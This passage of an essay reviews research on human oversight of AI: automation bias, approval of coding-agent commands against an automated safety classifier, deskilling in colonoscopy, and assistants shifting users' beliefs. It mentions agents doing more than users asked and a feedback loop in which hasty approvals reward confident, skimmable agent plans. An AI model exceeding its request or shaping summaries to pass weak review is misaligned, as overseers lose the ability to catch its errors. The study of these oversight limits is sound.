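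Kögel and colleagues suggest that claiming successes while rejecting failures may reflect an "illusion of control". The interviews don't support a purely self-serving explanation, since some users blamed themselves for errors the machine may have made. A simpler reading is that users have reason to look for another cause only after a failure, and the failure doesn't show them where that cause lies. Either way, a radiologist may describe her role differently after a good month than after a missed tumour, even if she worked the same way throughout.

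### Does binding measure agency?

The original binding experiment is also open to more than one interpretation, even though people don't know what their time estimates will reveal. The people who pressed the key intended to press it and knew that it caused the tone, whereas the magnetic twitch was involuntary and only happened to come before the tone. Critics therefore argue that binding reflects the belief that one event caused another, whether or not the person felt like an agent. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019) interprets the flight experiment partly in this way, as evidence that automation weakens people's perception of the link between an action and its effect.

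One reply comes from a 2024 experiment that used electrical muscle stimulation to produce involuntary movements. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* reports that the shift in the perceived time of the action clearly separated voluntary movements from involuntary ones. The paper interprets this shift as a reflection of intention, not of the causal link between action and tone. The BCI study by Noel and colleagues supports that interpretation for the action. The man's hand squeezed the ball before the tone whether or not he intended it to, but he perceived the squeeze at a different time when he did. The perceived time of the tone stayed the same, as one would expect if it depended on the apparent cause. The two parts of binding, the shift in the perceived time of the action and the shift in that of the tone, may therefore have different sources.

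Neither account of binding easily explains the results of the experiment with hidden partners. People showed binding for tones that another person had caused, which is odd if binding measures their own agency. When they worked with a computer, they showed no binding even for tones they knew they had caused, which is odd if it measures perceived causation.

Coyle and colleagues compared pressing a key with tapping one's own forearm, each followed by a beep after 250 milliseconds. Binding was 43 milliseconds for the key and 109 for the arm. They conclude that people have a stronger sense of agency when they tap their skin. That may be so, but people had the same control over the beep in both cases, so the extra binding can't be a sign of extra control.

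Bergström and colleagues (2022) note that it is unclear whether objective measures and people's own reports relate to the same kind of control. The two changed together in the flight experiment, but that comparison used only four levels of automation. Binding would also be hard to use in a hospital, because researchers have mostly measured it over delays of up to a couple of seconds, while the effects of approving a report may take months to appear.

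### An overseer who says she was in charge

A radiologist can have control without feeling it. If the assistant does all the work before she signs, she may come to see herself as a formality, even though she can refuse any draft. That belief would be false, but it could become true in practice if it led her to stop reading the drafts.

She can also feel in control when she isn't, and this is harder to notice. When she presses "approve", the screen confirms it, so the result matches her prediction whether or not the draft is right. If she read the draft first, she already had the words "no acute abnormality" in mind when she signed. They fit the report, and nothing on the screen shows that they came from software. The adaptive assistant could strengthen this impression, because she may feel more like the author when she finds less to disagree with.

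Her word is still good evidence about things she can see at once, such as whether the system saved her correction. It is much weaker evidence that she would have noticed a wrong draft, because she seldom learns which of the drafts she approved were wrong.

If she says that she is only clicking "approve", the hospital should give that more weight than if she says she is in charge. In the flight experiment, people's ratings fell as the computer took over, and an employee has little to gain from admitting that her check adds nothing. After an accident she may have a reason to say so, because a lack of control may excuse her. The hospital would do better to ask her regularly, before anyone knows how the cases turned out.

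The hospital can also test the radiologist's control directly by having her reject some drafts and checking that they stay out of the record. The volunteers with the virtual hand could have run a similar test by resting when they were supposed to imagine a squeeze. The hand would have closed anyway, which would have exposed the trick. To find out whether the radiologist rejects the right drafts, the hospital needs to plant errors in some of them.

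## Do people notice when the AI's advice is wrong?

Psychologists tested whether people notice automation errors decades before anyone asked a radiologist to approve an AI's draft. They gave people an automated aid that usually worked, made it fail at chosen moments, and counted how many failures people caught. The early experiments simulated flying because much of aviation was already automated.

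### Simulated flights

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing when it failed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. People missed failures because they had other work to do and left the monitoring to the machine, not simply because monitoring is dull.

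*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka's group published in 1999, which distinguished two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid didn't alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A radiologist makes an omission error if she misses a nodule that a draft report leaves out, and a commission error if she signs a draft describing a fracture that isn't there.

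Eighty students flew eight simulated flights with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned them that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the instruments in front of them showed something else. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right a little over 80% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

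Even so, the students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on about 20 events in 100. People might check a worse aid more carefully, so the real figure could be higher.

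In a second experiment, Skitka's group tried to reduce the errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did telling people that they must verify every instruction or showing the word "Verify" next to each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error helped with only one of them. People who received it made 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors. That makes sense, because people can check a wrong instruction, but they have nothing to check when the aid fails to give one.

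Parasuraman and Manzey argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Someone with several tasks looks less often at the one a reliable machine is handling. They may also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. On their account, both experts and novices are vulnerable.

### One dangerous command

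Programmers now face a version of this task many times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until recently, it asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Each request made the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well this gate works. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if they did.

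Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier that reviews each action in place of the user, and it blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance didn't change with the length of the session.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the check the default. The testers worked in an artificial workspace, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each of them saw only one dangerous command, so the results show how often the group caught such commands, but not whether a few testers were reliably careful or everyone was careful now and then.

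Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers and the check blocked safe commands in this experiment, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. The missing figure probably doesn't make the testers look better than they were, since people who block so few dangerous commands are unlikely to block many safe ones, but it matters more for the check.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because an AI model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

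Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But the check would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. One might expect a human reviewer to be most useful for those commands.

### What the human adds to the check

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. With the two totals, this is enough to fill in the whole table:

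| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring every command to pass both the human tester and the check would have blocked 943 of them (89.6%). The figure for the check alone is 89.0%, so the tester adds 0.6 percentage points.

One reason is that the testers caught few dangerous commands overall. The other is that they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5.2% of the ones it missed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software.

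The 0.6-point figure is a calculation, since nobody in the experiment worked alongside the check. Someone who did might see fewer prompts and stay more alert. But even if testers had caught 17% of the check's misses, their overall rate early in a session, the combined total would have been only about 91%. They might also have done worse, because people who know a program has already approved a command have less reason to read it.

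The radiologist's overall rate of catching wrong drafts is therefore a poor measure of what she adds to the assistant. If the assistant recommends rejecting most of the wrong drafts, she is most needed for the ones it recommends approving, and she may be least likely to catch those. A hospital could see her reject many wrong drafts and still not know whether she would have rejected any of them without the assistant's advice.

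The table covers only dangerous commands, but users can refuse commands for other reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. Users know best what they asked for, much as a BCI user knows best what she intended, while an automated check can only infer it from what the user has written. Human approval may therefore be more useful for catching unwanted actions than dangerous ones, if people read the approval prompts.

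### Prompts and plans

Approval figures suggest that people often don't notice when the AI's advice is wrong. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) had put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Similarly, a hospital that knew only that its radiologist signs 97% of drafts couldn't tell whether she was negligent or the drafts were good. The planted command makes the approval rate look worrying.

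Users approve plans less readily, however, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they caught an error, but the rejections do suggest that people read plans and form an opinion about them.

Differences in what people see may explain part of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval. Plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, but most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little.

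*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run. The paper analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt lacked information users needed. In 80, actions went through without a prompt, in some cases because users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

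A programmer who doesn't read the prompt lacks what Sterz and colleagues call self-control, at least in the sense of staying focused on the task. One who reads "python3 setup.py" carefully and still can't tell what it will do lacks epistemic access. Paying more attention would help only the first programmer. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so most of the misses were more likely due to inattention.

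*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that users may approve an agent's actions out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to get on with their work. A long record of approvals therefore doesn't mean that they have come to trust the agent. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts. This may be a reasonable choice for a project with nothing valuable in it, but users who make it are no longer checking individual actions.

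### Physicians with the evidence in front of them

The testers never found out that they had approved something dangerous. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested 223 physicians in two online experiments to see whether people recognize bad advice when they get quick feedback.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. According to the instructions, an AI had classified half the patients as high in sensitivity to a new drug and half as low. The physician saw a patient's label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

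The labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was the difference, 50. In the second experiment, 70% recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Patients labelled high | Patients labelled low | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): share given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
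| Experiment 1: average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): share given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments. In the first, they withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients labelled low. At the end, they rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5, somewhat above neutral, although they had just seen 60 outcomes that didn't support it. In the second experiment, they also came to believe that a drug with no effect worked.

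Part of the explanation may be that the labels influenced what evidence the physicians collected. In the first experiment, of the 30 patients labelled high, the average physician left only about three untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered anyway. The average rating for patients labelled high was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, as if many physicians hadn't allowed for recovery without the drug. Among patients labelled low, physicians left about 13 untreated on average, and their average rating was almost exactly right.

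But a lack of evidence doesn't explain the second experiment as easily, in which the average physician left about 19 of the patients labelled low untreated. Most of those 19 would have recovered, at the same rate as the treated patients, yet the physicians gave the drug an average rating of 47 for the group labelled low.

Vinas and colleagues recognise that following the AI might have been sensible. The disease was new to the physicians, who had no patient histories, and the instructions didn't say whether anyone had validated the system. In ordinary practice, doctors have good reason to follow established classifications unless they have strong evidence against them. This is a fair defence of how the physicians treated the first few patients, but it is less convincing for their ratings at the end, because they had just seen the drug's results.

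The experiments also don't show that advice from an AI is especially persuasive, because they had no comparison group that saw the same labels from another source or worked without labels. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made much the same mistakes with labels that the researchers hadn't explicitly presented as an AI's, so wrong labels may mislead people whoever supplies them. The physicians' attitudes to AI didn't predict how closely they followed the labels, so hiring sceptical overseers might not help much.

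The physicians could have judged the drug by its results, so they would still pass Baum and Laux's test for independent judgment. But they mostly didn't make full use of those results.

Flawed advice also misleads doctors making diagnoses. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians received recommendations from a chatbot. Those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those exposed to flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All the physicians had been trained in AI, which didn't prevent the effect but may have reduced it. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have done with no advice.

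### Rejecting good advice

People can also ignore advice that is right. *Humans and Automation*, an influential review, calls over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". It identifies false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 chest X-rays show a certain kind of tumour. An assistant flags nine of the ten, but also flags about 50 (5%) of the X-rays without a tumour, so only nine of its 59 alerts are correct. A radiologist who learns to dismiss the alerts will be right about 85% of the time, but will also dismiss nine real tumours. Her distrust is understandable, and telling her that the assistant finds 90% of tumours won't remove it.

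People are sometimes reluctant to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms the alternative, such as their own judgment, particularly after they have seen it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A radiologist who saw the assistant miss an obvious fracture on Monday might ignore its correct advice for the rest of the week, but forgive a colleague for the same mistake.

This matters more as the systems improve. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites comparisons in which AI outperformed physicians at diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment. Where that is true, a physician who overrides the AI will often make the decision worse.

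Suppose ten out of every 100 draft reports are wrong. The radiologist corrects five of those but introduces mistakes into five of the 90 good ones, so the reports are no more accurate than if she had signed them all unread. If a better system gets only two drafts in 100 wrong, and she corrects and introduces mistakes at the same rates, she will correct one report and introduce mistakes into about five.

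This example treats all mistakes as equal, but they aren't. If the one draft she corrects had missed a tumour, and the five she spoils only gain a harmless extra phrase, her check is still worthwhile. She could also spoil fewer good drafts by asking a colleague before she overrules one. But the example shows why counting the wrong drafts an overseer rejects isn't enough. A hospital that rewarded her only for those would encourage her to reject too many.

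Automation can help people even when they misuse it. The students in Skitka's study made new kinds of error with the aid but still performed better overall. People may often make fewer mistakes with an AI than without one, but oversight depends on whether they catch the mistakes the AI makes.

### When people do catch errors

People sometimes notice, and the experiments give some idea of when. In the study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people were good at detecting failures when they had nothing else to do. They also did better when the routine's reliability kept changing, perhaps because they never got used to leaving it unwatched. The students in Skitka's study who had no aid had the same gauges as everyone else but had to look at them, and they missed only 3% of the events at which the aid would have been silent.

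This suggests that people can catch many of the errors they miss. Even the testers caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts. People need enough attention to spare and a reason to look at the evidence themselves. Understanding the particular kind of error they may make also helps, though in Skitka's experiment that reduced only commission errors.

People also need good evidence to notice wrong advice, and sometimes they don't have it. Skitka's students had gauges that were clear and always correct. A radiologist's X-ray may be ambiguous, and if the assistant has cropped it, she may not have the whole image. She could therefore do worse than the students on hard cases. But she has spent years learning to read such images, and many participants in these experiments had no comparable expertise in their task.

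Despite the poor results of routine approval, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when these involve high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable if they do so rarely and carefully. The experiment measured how people review when prompts keep interrupting other work, and someone who checks two important changes a day might do much better. But this would need testing, because people may not pay close attention even when they know a change is important.

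A hospital could easily recreate the conditions in which people do badly. The junior radiologists in the Chinese study spent about two minutes on each patient when they had an AI draft. At that pace, a radiologist would review 50 drafts in an hour and 40 minutes. Reading an X-ray takes more thought than approving a command, so her attention may not fall as fast as the testers' did. But any decline would happen within a single shift, separately from any skill she might lose over years of working with the assistant.

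## How does long use of an assistant change the person's judgment?

Years of work with an assistant may change a radiologist's judgment. A break can help when her attention fades after 50 drafts, but it may not undo these longer-term changes. She could lose her skill at finding nodules because the assistant usually finds them for her. Her beliefs could also drift towards the assistant's. If its summaries keep describing a certain kind of faint shadow as an old scar, she may come to think that such shadows are nearly always scars. She could also adopt its categories as her own standard, and come to call a nodule "significant" only if the assistant would flag it.

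The evidence for these effects is uneven. Researchers have looked for lost skill in real clinics, but they have studied shifts in belief mostly in short experiments and have done very little research on changed standards.

### An irony from 1983

The worry that automation erodes skill is much older than AI assistants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed industrial operators whose machines had taken over most of their work. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, summarises their two remaining tasks as watching a system that normally works perfectly and stepping in under extreme conditions when it fails in an unfamiliar way. People are bad at the first task, and it gives them no practice for the second, so operators are less prepared for a failure the more reliable the system is.

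A radiologist who approves drafts is better off than these operators in one respect, because she still looks at X-rays all day. But checking a draft against an image may not exercise the same ability as working out what the image shows.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and after they introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided after the AI arrived because the centres were taking part in a trial, with the system on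 for some days and off for others.

Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many procedures in the second period as in the first, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Doctors in a hurry would find fewer adenomas even if their skill hadn't changed. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection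 rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be regression to the mean.

In the second period, doctors with the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, still below the unaided rate before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors in those trials had already lost some skill. But the figure also fits a simpler explanation, that busier clinics lowered detection on all days and the AI made up part of the loss. In a later exchange of letters, the researchers described the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

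A Norwegian trial has since tested one of these hypotheses. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is a rougher measure than adenoma detection because the doctor estimates the polyp's size by eye.

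| | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI in use on other days |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

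The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a radiologist who uses an assistant every day and has to work without it when the system goes down.

A Japanese study also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they started using AI. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors may have improved for other reasons during the three-year study, which could hide a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers AI and clinical reasoning more broadly, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

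All these studies measured what doctors find without AI. An overseer has to notice what the AI gets wrong while using it, which is a different ability. She might keep her unaided skill and still not use it when the AI's draft is on the screen.

Doctors who train with an assistant from their first day have no earlier skill to fall back on, and they may never develop one. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes losing expertise from "upskilling inhibition", which prevents people from gaining it. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* reports on a review that calls the second problem "never-skilling" and adds "mis-skilling", in which trainees learn the AI's errors. The Norwegian trial can't show whether assistants keep doctors from acquiring a skill, because even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies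 before it began.

### Answers people didn't work out

People can lose practice even at work they formally do themselves if they take the answers from an AI. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguishes it from handing a limited task to a tool such as a calculator.

The researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. In the first, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

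People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident (77%, compared with 65% for those without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

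The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Comparing the two groups gives a better estimate. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. Assuming it had no effect when they didn't consult it, consulting it lost them a correct answer about 27% of the time. That is still a large loss on puzzles that almost half of people solve unaided.

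In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance in a lottery, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. So people can do better with payment and feedback, but even then they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A radiologist has a much stronger reason to be careful than these participants had, but she rarely gets immediate feedback.

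These experiments observed people in one sitting, so they don't show what happens to people's reasoning over years. They do suggest how a person's skill could fade while she still appears to be using it. They also suggest that she might not notice, because her confidence could rise as her own contribution shrinks.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant can influence what people believe as well as which answers they give. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people tended to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later attitude survey shifted the same way.

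The paper describes the shift as probably temporary and no greater than those advertising ordinarily produces. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment's ethics, but it is less reassuring about daily use. Even if the effect fades overnight, someone who uses the same assistant every morning could renew it for years. An experiment with one writing task can't show whether repeated shifts add up, level off or provoke resistance.

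Warning people that an AI might try to persuade them seems to help them resist. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which only some participants read a general warning before talking with a chatbot that tried to change their views. The warning gave some protection. It may work less well with a writing assistant, because people can resist a claim that a chatbot argues for, but may not see a suggested ending to their own sentence as an argument.

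Telling people afterwards may do less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book and could keep it or take a cash bonus. After a debriefing message, the share who kept the book fell by only 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the group. Some who kept it may have liked the book. But a radiologist who learns that her assistant has been overconfident about old scars might also keep the belief she took from it, because by then it seems to be her own.

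### When the standard changes

A radiologist who has lost skill can find out, because she will struggle on a day when the assistant is down. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health says that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI isn't there. If the radiologist believes that faint shadows are nearly always scars, she can check that too, by looking up how many turned out to be something else.

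A changed standard is the hardest of the three effects for her to notice, because she would use that same standard to check herself. Suppose the assistant never flags nodules below a certain size, and after two years she no longer thinks they are worth mentioning. If she rereads her old reports that mention small nodules, they will seem overcautious. When the assistant is down, she will work confidently and leave out the same nodules. A colleague who uses the same assistant will agree with her. She is in a similar position to the patient who had to judge his brain stimulator while in a mood it had helped produce.

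Naito suggests how this could happen. A power plant operator can compare a temperature with a normal range that someone else has set, but a person checking an AI's text or reasoning has to rely on their own sense of what is normal. AI output is more regular than human writing, so with enough exposure people may come to treat its patterns as normal. An error in the usual format would then seem less strange. If Naito is right, paying more attention wouldn't solve the problem.

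Naito presents this theory as a conditional argument, not as the result of a long-term study. Experience could also have the opposite effect, since someone who has read 10,000 drafts might be quicker to notice an odd one. Naito accepts that people may get better at choosing between the options an AI presents, but is concerned that they will overlook dangers that aren't mentioned in any of them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people's standards can move. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a task in which people saw 12 faces and decided whether the group looked more sad or more happy. They first did this alone for 150 trials. For the next 300, they gave an answer, saw a biased algorithm's answer and could then change their own. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed. Working with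 the algorithm also made their own judgments more biased than before.

That change took a few hundred quick judgments, not years. But judging faces at a glance is very different from reading an X-ray, and radiologists have training and outside references that might keep their standards from shifting.

A radiologist might adopt her assistant's standard, as trainees adopt their teachers', and make fewer mistakes overall if it is better than the one she started with. But she could not catch the mistakes that come from the standard itself, even if she read every image before looking at the assistant's draft.

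### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine several of these concerns into an argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They summarise it in four words: "Oversight degrades the overseer." The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To oversee an agent, a person needs expert knowledge of the task, sustained attention and an understanding of what the agent is doing.
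2. When the agent does the work, the person has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and solve problems.
3. These abilities therefore weaken, and the person relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, hasty approvals reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make careful checking even less likely.

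The first two steps are plausible, and the colonoscopy study and interviews with developers give some support to the third. But much of the evidence is self-reported, and the Norwegian trial counts against any simple version of the claim. The fourth step would be the most serious, because the overseer's decline would then change the system too. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but don't show that it has happened.

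Their slogan also blurs the distinction between delegating work and overseeing it. Most of the evidence concerns people who let an AI do their work, whereas an investigator who spends every day tracing an agent's errors might become better at finding them. The slogan applies better to the people Mitchell and colleagues mainly have in mind, who, like the radiologist, use an agent to get their own work done and are supposed to check it at the same time.

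They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it will fail.

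### Surgeons who can't open an abdomen

Tools have always replaced some skills, often without much harm. Tanner also quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many complications.

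In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, impaired or misleading.

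That condition is hard to meet in oversight. The surgeons could give up the old skill because they could eventually treat the new technique's complications without it, and a surgeon usually knows when a complication occurs. A radiologist may get no sign that the assistant's draft is wrong. If she gives up the skill of reading X-rays, something else has to find the assistant's errors.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of school mathematics, argues that calculators and spreadsheets took over narrow tasks and left the reasoning to the student, while generative AI can take over the reasoning as well. It reports a decline in retained knowledge, which it says the older tools didn't cause. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't mean narrow tools are safe. The Polish system only marked suspected growths on a screen, and the doctors' unaided detection still fell.

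Supporters of the reallocation view can reply that supervising is a skill in its own right, and the one an overseer needs. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists what it involves: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of its actions, being able to control it and intervening in time. A radiologist could get better at much of this by using her assistant. She might learn, for example, that it often misses fractures near the edge of an image.

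A radiologist who knows where to look must also be able to recognise a fracture. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any, and who may lose the ability to sense when a necessary clause is missing. The article proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. This is a good test for lost skill, but a radiologist whose standard had changed would pass it, because she would do the job confidently in the assistant's way.

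### What long-term studies would need to measure

The Polish study compared periods of about three months. The Norwegian trial lasted longer, but it measured detection after people stopped using the AI. The experiments on writing, puzzles and faces tested people over one task or a few hundred trials. None of these studies followed overseers for years to see whether they became worse at catching an assistant's errors while using it.

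A study of whether long use of an assistant changes radiologists' judgment would need a comparison group that works without AI, which will be harder to find as more hospitals adopt it. It would also need to judge the radiologists by what happened to their patients, because comparing a radiologist's reports with those of colleagues who use the same assistant wouldn't reveal a shift they all shared.

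A hospital's archive could supply the missing baseline. Researchers could mix X-rays that a radiologist read before she had the assistant into her current work and see whether she reads them differently now. A difference wouldn't show that the assistant caused the change, since medical guidelines and her own experience change too. But if she now leaves out nodules she once reported, and some of those patients later developed cancer, she would have evidence about the change that doesn't depend on how she judges X-rays now.

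## Can a human and an assistant together be the overseer?

If years of working with an assistant have shaped what a radiologist notices and what she calls significant, her judgment may no longer exist separately from the assistant's. One response is to treat the radiologist and the assistant as a single overseer. Some philosophers think that a person and a tool can form one thinking system, and some AI researchers have designed training methods in which a person and several copies of an AI supervise together.

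### Otto's notebook

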